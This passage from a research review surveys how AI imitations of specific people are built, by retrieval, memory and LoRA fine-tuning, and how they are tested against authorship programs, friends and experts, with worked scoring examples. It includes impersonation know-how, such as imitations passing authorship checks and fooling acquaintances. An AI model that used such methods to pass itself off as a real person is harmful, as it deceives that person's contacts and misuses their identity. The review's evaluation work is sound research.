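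Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss in *CloneMem*. They generated diaries, posts and messages for ten invented people, then compared a plain search of these documents with two memory systems, A-Mem and Mem0, which reorganise or condense what they store. When each method could return 20 results to GPT-4o-mini, the plain search found 40 per cent of the relevant documents, A-Mem 39 per cent and Mem0 25 per cent. The researchers attribute the loss to condensing, which they say weakens the link to the original documents.

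The answers differed less than the searches did. On a scale from 0 to 1 for accuracy and use of personal memories, answers based on the plain search scored 0.74, those based on A-Mem 0.72 and those based on Mem0 0.69. Even when given exactly the right documents, the model scored only 0.83. The test doesn't settle whether IMPersona's three layers are useful, because neither A-Mem nor Mem0 has them and the test used invented lives, which are tidier than real ones. Summaries are probably most useful for questions about long stretches of someone's life, and the original messages for particular details and wording.

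### Fine-tuning on the target's messages

The other methods change only what the model reads, while fine-tuning changes its weights. Each training example consists of a conversation up to some point and the reply that the target actually sent. If *x* is the conversation and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, training adjusts the model to increase

Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

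The sum runs over all the tokens in the reply. This is pre-training on a much smaller scale, with one person's replies as the text to predict.

Shi and colleagues' largest training sets averaged about 13,000 examples per person, each with a reply of about 20 tokens, for a total of around 260,000 tokens of the person's own words. The model they trained, Llama 3.1 8B, has about 8 billion weights. Adjusting all the weights on so little text can damage a model. Guo and colleagues found that it made theirs substantially worse, and Shi and colleagues noticed that models trained this way often changed the subject at random.

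Both teams therefore used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed as a cheap way to adapt large models. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The *rank*, *r*, is small. Guo and colleagues used 4, and Shi and colleagues used 8. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *B* starts as all zeros, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. In practice, builders also multiply *BA* by a constant that sets the strength of the change.

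LoRA restricts *BA* so that every row is a mixture of the same *r* rows of *A*. It can alter the whole matrix, but only in a few independent ways. It therefore trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k* (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). GPT-3, an early large model, has 12,288 × 12,288 matrices, with about 151 million numbers each. At rank 4, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers for each matrix, about 1,500 times fewer.

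Such a small set of numbers can be enough because the model can already do most of what the new task requires. Hu, Shen and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model needs only a low-rank change, and for GPT-3 they found that a rank of 1 or 2 could suffice. Their tasks included summarising conversations and writing database queries, but the idea plausibly extends to imitation. Llama can already write in lower case and complain about buses, so training on Nadia's messages only has to make it do so more often.

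LoRA also makes it cheap to imitate many people. A full copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, while a LoRA file for it takes up about 35 megabytes. A service could imitate a hundred people with one copy of the model and a hundred LoRA files, which would take about 354 gigabytes instead of the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies. Shi and colleagues put the computing cost of their training at under five dollars.

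Fine-tuning should capture whatever appears in almost every message, such as length, punctuation and favourite phrases, but it is less suited to facts that come up a few times in ten years. One of Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models, which had no separate memory, told a friend of the target that its first expensive purchase had been a 4K camera. The friend couldn't remember the target ever being interested in photography. *Bayesian-LoRA* also points out that ordinary LoRA produces one fixed change to the weights and no measure of uncertainty, so a model trained on 500 of Nadia's messages will sound about as confident as one trained on 13,000.

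Some builders add information that the words leave out. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes a twin made by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on a person's answers, with extra tokens that record the conversation's timing and rhythm because these are related to the person's cognitive state.

Ye and colleagues trained a single LoRA on everyone in their study, so it could learn how people talk on video calls but not how one person differs from the rest. To capture those differences, they trained a *steering vector* for each person on that person's speech and Big Five scores. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal activity while it writes. They limited each vector's size to a tenth of the typical size of the activity it was added to.

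### Combining the methods

Since fine-tuning mainly supplies style and retrieval mainly supplies content, many builders combine them. Guo and colleagues asked their volunteer's imitations what films and programmes they liked. The fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer of mysteries and science fiction. The model with retrieval answered action and fantasy and named *The Lord of the Rings*, in less individual language. The model that used both methods gave a short, specific answer, mostly science fiction like *Interstellar*. Guo and colleagues present this as a successful combination of style and detail, but the answers are inconsistent about what the volunteer likes, and a specific title makes a reply more convincing whether or not it is correct.

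They also tested how much of the archive to use, starting with the most recent year and adding older ones, on a model with both fine-tuning and A-Mem. The imitation's wording grew closer to the volunteer's real replies until it had about eight years of messages, then levelled off and got slightly worse. Old messages may reflect habits that the volunteer has dropped. The test covered only one volunteer, though, and overlap in wording is weak evidence of whether the imitation's opinions matched the volunteer's.

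| Study | Model | Text in the prompt | Search or memory | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Autobiography, personality, writing habits | 50 chunks of old messages | None |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B; also Claude, GPT-4o and o1 | Sample chat for the prompted models | Three layers of memories | LoRA for Llama only |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Retrieved messages or memories | Five results from plain search or A-Mem | LoRA in some versions |
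| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Short profile and three excerpts | None | Shared LoRA and steering vectors in some versions |

Researchers who want twins to answer surveys have mostly relied on the prompt alone. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, one group pasted in the transcript of a two-hour interview, and another pasted in the person's answers to a 500-question survey. A record of that size fits entirely in the prompt, so there is no need to search it.

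### What commercial services do

Some companies offer conversations with the dead without having a model invent replies. King's College London distinguishes services that index recordings from those that generate new conversation from uploaded messages, posts and voice samples. According to Fortune (2024), StoryFile is the first kind, and matches a user's question to the most relevant video the person recorded. Freethink's *Chatting with my own HereAfter* describes a similar service, HereAfter AI, which retrieves the person's recorded answers in the form of a conversation. HereAfter AI's *How does HereAfter work?* explains that the standard service needs the person to record memories in its app, so a family with only old text messages can't use it. These services also can't answer a question the person never addressed. If Nadia had never talked about the high street, an archive of her recordings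 could only play the closest thing she had said.

Other services generate the replies. Project December asks customers to fill in a questionnaire about the dead person's life and character, so its method is close to putting a persona in a prompt. NDTV reports that You, Only Virtual builds its "versonas" from a person's texts, voice recordings and other data.

Delphi, which makes "digital minds" of living people such as authors and coaches, uses retrieval. VentureBeat reports that Delphi's software finds the most relevant passages in the owner's material and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Pinecone, which supplies Delphi's database, explains in *Fast, Accurate Retrieval for Creators at Scale* that each digital mind has its own section of the database, and that Delphi can delete all of a creator's data with one command. Fine-tuning makes partial deletion harder. A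 builder can delete Nadia's whole LoRA file, but removing the influence of a single message generally requires retraining the file without that message.

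## Whether readers and friends can tell the difference

An imitation of someone is a good likeness if people who know that person take it for the real thing. Friends will only take part in so many experiments, so a lot of research starts with a narrower test, in which a computer checks whether a text matches the person's writing style.

### How authorship tests compare texts

Forensic linguists compared writing styles long before language models existed. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, describe two criminal cases in which the perpetrators texted in their victims' names, copying the victims' habits to mislead investigators.

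Computer programs can make similar comparisons. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of program on machine-written imitations. An *attribution* program learns from texts by, say, 100 known authors and then ranks those authors by how likely each is to have written a new text. A *verification* program decides whether two texts are by the same person. A third kind measures how far a new text is from a statistical profile of an author's vocabulary and sentence patterns. The fourth was GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing.

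Many of these programs rely on *style embeddings*, which are supposed to place texts close together if they are similar in style, whatever their meaning. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) describes one way to train such a program. Researchers take two comments that one author wrote in different conversations, plus a comment by someone else from one of those conversations. They adjust the program until the author's two comments lie closer together than the two comments from the shared conversation. Since the topic doesn't help, the program has to learn how the author writes.

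Gupta and Ishihara tested six style embeddings on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people, measuring the distance between two reviews as 1 minus their cosine similarity. With the best embedding, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. A threshold of 0.26 best separated the two groups. When one pair of each kind was compared, the same-author pair was closer together 96 per cent of the time.

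Which automated judge is more accurate depends on the kind of text. Abbas had a style embedding and GPT-4o each read a 500-word passage and pick which of two continuations the original author had written. When GPT-4o had also written the fake continuations, the embedding was right 82 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 68 per cent. On podcast transcripts the embedding scored 100 per cent and GPT-4o 33 per cent, which is worse than guessing. On fiction GPT-4o was more accurate, with 96 per cent to the embedding's 70.

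### Imitating ordinary writers from a few samples

Wang and colleagues collected emails, blog posts, news articles and forum posts by 400 people. GPT-4.1 summarized each text in their test set. Another model then used the summary and five other samples of the same person's writing to write a text with that content in that person's style. For comparison, some models got only the summary. The six models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

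The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each figure is the share of texts for which the attribution program's top five guesses included the right author.

| Kind of text | Authors to choose from | Real texts | Imitations with five samples | Imitations with no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Emails | 150 | 80% | 60% | 29% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 90% | 36% | 19% |
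| Blog posts | 100 | 96% | 44% | 20% |

The samples helped, but the imitated forum and blog posts still scored far below the real texts. The news figures measure almost nothing about style. A model shown no samples of a journalist's writing still scored 88 per cent, probably because journalists cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject. The verification program accepted even more of the imitated news articles, about 93 per cent, when the model had seen no samples. For blogs it accepted only 17 to 21 per cent, even with samples.

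Giving a model ten samples instead of two made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. For emails, the share of imitations with the right author in the top five fell from 69 to 36 per cent, averaged over three models. This is a problem for developers who use retrieval, because a search also picks messages by topic. Retrieving only Nadia's messages about traffic, for example, may show the model a narrower range of how she writes.

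These were models from 2024 and early 2025. Gupta and Ishihara tested six that were available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They picked the 100 Amazon reviewers whose own reviews were most consistent in style, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if it was within a distance of 0.26 from the person's own reviews. Each person's real reviews all lay within that distance of one another, so the real person would always have passed.

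Four of the models succeeded between 0 and 1.5 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Claude's imitations were an average distance of 0.38 from the target's reviews, about as far as a review by another customer. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, largely by copying. It reused 743 of the reviewers' sentences word for word, and 690 when a longer prompt told it not to copy. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between one half of their reviews and the other. One reviewer had complained that persuading Fitbit to add something was the hard part, and Gemini's review of another product made the same complaint with "the developers" in place of Fitbit.

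A style score can reward plagiarism, so researchers have started to measure style and copying separately. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) scores style by averaging the results of six attribution programs, and treats heavy overlap with the author's text used in training as a sign of copying.

Gupta and Ishihara found that the more alike a reviewer's samples were, the easier the reviewer was to imitate. Nadia writes differently to her brother and to her employer, so she should be harder to imitate. But more elaborate methods may do better than a simple prompt. Gupta and Ishihara cite an earlier study in which more strategic attacks got imitations past authorship checks up to 78 per cent of the time.

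### Imitating well-known authors

Fine-tuning makes a very large difference, at least for professional authors who have published many books. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

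Readers then saw two unlabelled passages, one by a human and one by a model, beside the author's original, and chose the one that better captured the author's style. In separate trials, they chose the better-written passage without seeing the original. The readers were 516 college graduates and the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the model's passage with probability *p*, the odds in its favour are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds in the human's favour are the reverse, (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing one by the other gives

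odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

For the expert readers judging style, the ratio was 0.16. Its square root is 0.4, so *p* is 0.4/1.4, or about 29 per cent. For the graduates, *p* was about 51 per cent, so they had no clear preference on style.

The researchers next fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Expert readers now chose the model's passage 74 per cent of the time for style and 58 per cent for quality, and the graduates chose it 80 per cent of the time for style and 70 per cent for quality. The fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned ones. The researchers checked for copied passages and found none, so plagiarism doesn't explain the improvement.

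*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes how professional writers reacted when they learned that they had preferred the machine's work. Many decided that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention than in the quality of the result.

Readers in this experiment compared the models' imitations of Rushdie or Atwood with other people's imitations, so they never had to tell a model from the author. The comparison was also uneven, since the human imitators worked from 20 excerpts while the fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published. Very few people leave that much text. The median cost of $81 per author implies about three million tokens of training, more than ten times what Shi and colleagues had for each of their targets. Within the range tested, authors with more text weren't easier to imitate, which is mildly encouraging for smaller archives,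 but even the author with the least text left far more than most people's messages would provide.

### An imitation of Daniel Dennett

Readers who know an author's thinking can judge an imitation by its ideas as well as its prose. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, now several generations old, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, such as whether people have free will and whether dogs feel pain. The model answered each question four times, and the researchers kept whatever it wrote. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

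The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected them to reach 80 per cent. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* reports that the 98 ordinary participants, who answered only five questions, averaged 1.2 correct answers, when guessing would give one.

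The experts' score is better than it looks, because each question included four machine answers alongside Dennett's, and one convincing machine answer could be enough to mislead them. Suppose an expert rejects each machine answer two times in three, never rejects Dennett's, and guesses among whatever is left. This expert will pick Dennett's answer about 52 per cent of the time. So the experts may have recognised most of the machine's answers and still got half the questions wrong.

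Dennett told Vice that most of the answers were "pretty good", a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and a few of the best said something he "would sign on to". The percentages don't distinguish these cases, because an expert who chose a machine answer is counted as wrong whether it was a fair statement of Dennett's position or a well-phrased mistake. Eric Schwitzgebel also told Vice that this wasn't a Turing test, since nobody could ask the model a follow-up question. He said a better test would be a long discussion with someone who knows how chatbots work.

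### Three minutes with a friend

Shi and colleagues built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 of those people's acquaintances, from casual contacts to siblings. Each participant got a topic and chatted for three minutes, knowing the partner was either the real person or a model. They then rated the partner from 1 for "definitely AI" to 7 for "definitely human". Some topics needed little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, while others asked about a favourite holiday or a family tradition.

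| Chat partner | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| The real person | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all available messages, with three-layer memory | 44% |
| The same model without memory | 42% |
| Llama fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35% |
| Llama fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% |
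| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% |

A small fine-tuned model beat much larger models that relied on prompting. The best configuration scored 44 per cent over 108 chats and Claude scored 25 per cent over 96, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The elaborate memory raised the fine-tuned model's score only from 42 to 44 per cent, which is well within chance variation. With memory, its average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on personal topics but fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on general ones. Shi and colleagues noticed that models sometimes forced a remembered detail into a chat where it didn't belong.

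Participants also judged the real person to be a machine in 29 per cent of chats. They knew that some of their partners were models, and a real person can do little to prove they are human in three minutes of small talk. A perfect imitation would therefore score about 71 per cent in this test, not 100.

Being close to the target didn't help participants much in spotting a model. The two significant predictors of success were how often they texted the target and how much experience they had with AI. Good friends and siblings who rarely texted the target had trouble. A brother who mostly sees his sister in person knows her opinions of their relatives, but he may have little idea how she types.

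### The same replies before strangers and acquaintances

Guo and colleagues tested how much judgments depend on whether the judge knows the target. The only target was the volunteer with ten years of messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked six replies to each question, one real and five from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile covering the volunteer's education, work and demographic details.

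The acquaintances put the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers ranked replies from one imitation, a model with a memory system and no fine-tuning, above the volunteer's own. They were probably favouring the reply that best fit the profile, and a real person's offhand answers often don't fit their own profile well. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a British study with a similar result, in which a model wrote contributions in the names of guests on *Question Time*, the BBC's political debate programme. These were rated more authentic, relevant and coherent than what the guests had really said.

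Half of the 60 questions were everyday chat, such as what news the volunteer had seen lately, and half asked about lasting opinions. Fine-tuning mattered most in everyday chat, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions. The acquaintances preferred models that combined the two approaches. The model with both fine-tuning and retrieval beat retrieval alone 69 per cent of the time and fine-tuning alone 61 per cent.

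One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer had chosen big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The fine-tuned model said the choice was tough and both had their appeal, then asked the question back. The version with fine-tuning and memory replied that small cities were too slow, and the acquaintances ranked this reply highest among the imitations. The fine-tuned model sounded like a friend avoiding the question, but the acquaintances seem to have wanted an opinion as well as a familiar manner.

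The study had only one target, seven acquaintances and five strangers, so it can't show how much its results depend on who the volunteer was. The researchers also seem to have treated each judge's many rankings as independent in their significance tests, so the differences are less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

### The Personal Imitation Game

In the game run by Wellyanto and colleagues, an interrogator has ten minutes to tell the target from the impersonator. They first ran it with only human players. Ten groups of three friends played three rounds each, taking turns as interrogator, target and impersonator, and the winners got money. Interrogators picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57 per cent).

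The AI then played games with 20 friends of the lead author, who had known him for two to thirteen years and did not know that an AI was taking part. In one set of games, the author was absent. The AI and a friend each impersonated him, and another friend had to pick the real one. The interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. In the other set, the author played as himself against the AI, and the interrogators chose him in 13 of 20 rounds and the AI in 7.

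The numbers are too small to rank the AI above the friends and below the author. Suppose every interrogator had flipped a coin to decide. The chance of exactly *k* heads in *n* flips is the number of ways to choose *k* of the flips, divided by 2ⁿ. For ten flips, the chance of seven or more heads is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 17 per cent. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so we double the figure to get 34 per cent.

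| Round | Result | Chance of a split this uneven from coin flips | Result needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend against friend | 17 of 30 | 58% | 21 of 30 |
| AI against friend, author absent | 7 of 10 | 34% | 9 of 10 |
| Author against AI | 13 of 20 | 26% | 15 of 20 |

None of the results differs significantly from chance, but the study is too small to show that the interrogators were guessing. The 95 per cent confidence interval for how often they picked the author over the AI runs from 43 to 82 per cent, so the AI could be slightly more convincing than the author, or his friends could recognise him about four times out of five.

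The human rounds also suggest that the game may be hard to win. If friends can barely pick each other out when another friend is the impersonator, ten minutes of planning how to rescue an elephant may not offer many clues, and a machine that does about as well as a friend hasn't done anything remarkable. The rules made the game harder by banning the obvious questions about shared memories. Still, interrogators who guessed right were more confident than those who guessed wrong (86 versus 72 on a 100-point scale), so some of them had probably noticed real clues.

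Several details made the author's own games hard to interpret. He answered two chats at once while each copy of the AI handled one, which may have made him less convincing as himself. All the interrogators had read the AI's messages in an earlier round, and half had just spent a round impersonating him. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

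### How people recognise a writer

After the human rounds, Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players about how they had told their friends apart. They sorted the answers into 12 kinds of clue and found that most groups relied on only four: choice of words, small typing habits such as typos and emoji, how organised the person seemed, and how sociable they seemed. Players seldom mentioned values and preferences, which would matter most for Nadia and the high street. The topics partly explain this, since discussing a runaway train gives players little reason to express political opinions.

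The AI lost games by overdoing the author's style. One friend noticed too many emoji, and another saw "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third pointed out that the author does say "let's gooooo", but at the end of a conversation, so the AI had used the right phrase at the wrong time. Many automatic tests roughly count favourite words, and could easily score that as a success.

Other clues came from how the players behaved. One interrogator insulted both players as a test, and the AI didn't object, although the real author would have. The AI sometimes replied to several messages at once in a neat summary. It also mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, which left a friend wondering whether the author had ever been to New York. The author gave himself away to another friend by mentioning New Orleans, where the two of them had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw that exchange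 but didn't take it up.

Participants in Shi and colleagues' study had more freedom, and they found that asking about the present worked on every model. They asked, for example, what the target thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show or what was going on wherever the target was sitting, and the models lacked this information. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't help because the models stayed in character, and the standard tricks for confusing chatbots were unreliable. Questions about the present may stop working too, since a model that can search the web can read about the halftime show, and one with access to the target's phone could find out where the target is.

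### Comparing the four tests

| Test | Judges | What they judged | Rival | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | 25 experts, 302 blog readers, 98 others | One written answer per question, no time limit given | Dennett's answer among four by the model | GPT-3 |
| Shi and colleagues | 114 acquaintances of 12 targets | A three-minute chat with one partner | None present; the partner was the target or a model | Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 |
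| Guo and colleagues | 7 acquaintances and 5 strangers, one target | Single replies, ranked | The real reply and four other imitations | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | 20 friends of one target | A ten-minute chat with two players | The target, or a friend impersonating him | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

We can't compare the percentages from these studies directly, because guessing would produce a different score in each. Guessing gives 20 per cent in the Dennett test, about 17 per cent for first place among Guo and colleagues' six replies, and 50 per cent in the Personal Imitation Game. The three-minute chats have no fixed guessing rate, since a suspicious judge can call everyone a machine, so the figure to compare with there is the 71 per cent for real people.

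The result also depends on whom the AI competes against. Wellyanto and colleagues' interrogators chose the same AI in 70 per cent of rounds against a friend and 35 per cent against the person being imitated, though with so few rounds some of that drop may be chance. A friend can be a poor impersonator, and beating one shows that the AI has studied the target's messages more thoroughly than the friend has, which is to be expected.

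Single replies and live chats also test different abilities. A model can give a good answer about big cities and then respond poorly when someone disagrees with it. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models often failed to convince their judges because they abruptly changed the subject, which a judge who sees one reply at a time would not notice.

All four tests used models that newer ones have since replaced. Models have quickly become better at the older test of passing for any human, rather than a specific person. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a human in 50 per cent of games in one series of experiments, and GPT-4.5 with a persona in 73 per cent. A newer model would probably also do better in a chat with Nadia's friends, since much of what gave the imitations away was generic chatbot behaviour such as enthusiasm and tidy summaries.

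Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models than any other study here, using Amazon reviews, and most of the models failed almost completely. But the models had only three reviews to learn from, and the style embedding used to judge them may catch differences that a friend would overlook. The best results so far came from fine-tuning, on Chakrabarty and colleagues' novelists and Shi and colleagues' volunteers, and both studies used models well behind those available now. Fine-tuning a current model on one person's messages and letting a few hundred of that person's acquaintances chat with it would be more informative than any of the tests in the table.

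### What passing such a test does not show

A judge can reject a reply only if it clashes with something the judge knows. If Nadia's brother has never heard her talk about the high street, he will accept either answer if it sounds like her. If he has heard her complain about her mother's walk from the car park, he may object, but then he already knew roughly what she thought and didn't need the imitation. People are most likely to consult an imitation on questions the target never discussed, where even the best judges have little to check the reply against.

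A long chat won't show whether an imitation gets a person's values right if it stays on safe subjects. Interrogators in the Personal Imitation Game spent ten minutes with each imitation and hardly ever relied on the target's values, so the author's AI could have given him the opposite politics without losing a round.

The tests may also make imitations easier to detect than they would be in everyday life. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that their interrogators were looking for an impostor, while people who receive an ordinary message tend to assume that it comes from the named sender. An imitation that careful friends can detect may still fool them when they are busy.

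An imitation can also fail a test without having the wrong opinions. Guo and colleagues' retrieval models were comparatively good on opinions but finished behind the fine-tuned models overall.

Of the judges, only Dennett could say whether an answer matched his views. He found that the model's answers, though written in much the same style, ranged from ones he would endorse to ones that got his arguments wrong. Experts on his work often couldn't tell which answers were his.

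## How predictions of a person's answers are scored

Dennett had to read each machine answer and decide whether he agreed with it. When an answer is a number on a scale, a researcher can compare the target's number with the model's. Researchers can combine these comparisons into one score in several ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found a set of digital twins promising, while Peng and colleagues tested twins of people from the same group and found them poor. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, trace the disagreement to the scoring methods the two teams used.

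### Two invented predictors

Suppose four people in Nadia's town rate three proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support).

| Person | Run more buses | Raise council tax | Close the high street to cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Priya | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Nadia | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| Omar | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 80 | 20 | 50 |

The bottom row holds the *item means*, the average human answer to each question. Predictor A gives everyone the item means, so it predicts 80, 20 and 50 for both Nadia and Tom. Predictor B adds 10 to each true answer, so it predicts 100, 40 and 50 for Nadia and 80, 20 and 60 for Tom.

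Predictor A is the better choice for a council that wants to know the average support for each proposal, because it gets all three averages exactly right. It contains no information about how Nadia's views differ from her neighbours', so Predictor B is better for that question.

### Accuracy

For answers on a numerical scale, Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both define accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error) / (range of the scale)

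The mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and answer. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the twin answers 6. The error is 1, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83 per cent. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Researchers also use exact matching for questions whose options have no natural order, such as religion.

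Predictor A is 10 points off in six of the twelve cells and exactly right in the other six, so its average error is 5 points and its accuracy is 95 per cent. Predictor B is 10 points off in every cell, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Predictor A therefore scores higher, even though it doesn't distinguish Nadia from Tom.

Random guessing also scores well above zero on accuracy. If the true answer on a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, a random guess is off by 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. The average error is 1.7 points, which gives an expected accuracy of 71 per cent. If the true answer is 1, the average error is 3 points and the expected accuracy is 50 per cent. When people's answers are spread evenly over the seven options, random guessing scores 62 per cent overall, and always giving the middle answer scores 71 per cent. On the real questions that Peng and colleagues used, random guesses scored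 62.9 per cent, so an accuracy of 75 per cent is only about 12 points better than guessing.

The more demanding comparison is with Predictor A, which researchers call the *item-mean baseline*. A fair version has to leave out the answer of the person it predicts. Our prediction of 80 for Tom included his own answer of 70, and the average of the other three answers is 83.3. Predictor A's accuracy falls to 93.3 per cent when we leave out each person's own answer. Ahn and colleagues do this by dividing people into five groups and predicting each group's answers from the averages of the other four. The correction is tiny when there are thousands of people.

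The item mean has an advantage over a twin because it uses other people's answers to the question being predicted. Those answers don't exist for a new question, so a twin that is less accurate than the item mean might still be useful. But its accuracy isn't evidence that it has captured anything about the individual.

### Accuracy relative to the person's own consistency

Researchers can also express test-retest consistency as an accuracy. Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 people 88 questions a second time and scored the new answers as if they were predictions of the old ones. The average accuracy was 82 per cent, which is a fairer target for a digital twin than 100 per cent.

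Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, define a ratio that allows for this:

normalized accuracy = (accuracy of the predictions) / (accuracy of the person's own repeated answers)

A value of 1 means that the model predicts the person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them. Using this ratio avoids penalizing a model for the person's own inconsistency. Matching 60 per cent of someone's yes-or-no answers is a poor result if that person repeats 95 per cent of them, but a much better one if the person repeats only 65 per cent.

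But the item mean raises both the accuracy and the consistency in this ratio. Suppose our four people answer again a month later, and their new answers differ from their first by 4 points on average, a consistency of 0.96. Predictor A's normalized accuracy is then 0.95/0.96, or 0.99, and Predictor B's is 0.94. A reader who saw only the 0.99 might think Predictor A copied each person almost perfectly.

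The ratio also doesn't show how consistent people were. If everyone answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, their second answers match their first answers half the time. A random guesser also matches them half the time, and so gets a perfect ratio of 1. Park and colleagues planned to report the ratio but now give accuracy and consistency side by side in their main text, which is clearer. They also couldn't calculate a ratio of errors for people who repeated every answer exactly, because the formula would divide by their error of zero.

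### Correlation across questions and across people

Constant error doesn't affect correlation, so Predictor B isn't penalized for being 10 points too high. Researchers calculate correlation in two ways, which measure different things. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both.

One way is to take a single person and correlate the predictions with that person's answers across all the questions. Write *x*ₚᵢ for person *p*'s answer to question *i* and *g*ₚᵢ for the prediction. The correlation for person *p* is

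*r*ₚ = Σ (*x*ₚᵢ − *x̄*ₚ)(*g*ₚᵢ − *ḡ*ₚ) / √[Σ (*x*ₚᵢ − *x̄*ₚ)² · Σ (*g*ₚᵢ − *ḡ*ₚ)²]

where the sums run over the questions, and *x̄*ₚ and *ḡ*ₚ are that person's average answer and average prediction. Tom's answers average 43.3, and their differences from that average are 26.7, −33.3 and 6.7. Predictor A's predictions average 50, with differences of 30, −30 and 0. The products add up to 800 + 1,000 + 0 = 1,800. The bottom of the fraction is √(1,867 × 1,800), or 1,833, so the correlation is 0.98.

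The correlation is high only because most people like buses and dislike taxes. It would be high for almost anyone in town, so it is not evidence of an accurate prediction of Tom in particular.

The other way is to take a single question and correlate across people:

*r*ᵢ = Σ (*x*ₚᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ)(*g*ₚᵢ − *ḡ*ᵢ) / √[Σ (*x*ₚᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ)² · Σ (*g*ₚᵢ − *ḡ*ᵢ)²]

Now the sums run over people, and the averages are for question *i*. The result is high only if the model predicts higher answers for the people who answered higher. Predictor B scores 1 on every question. Predictor A predicts the same number for everybody, so its differences from the average are all zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Peng and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of zero, because leaving them out of the average would reward a model for giving everyone the same answer.

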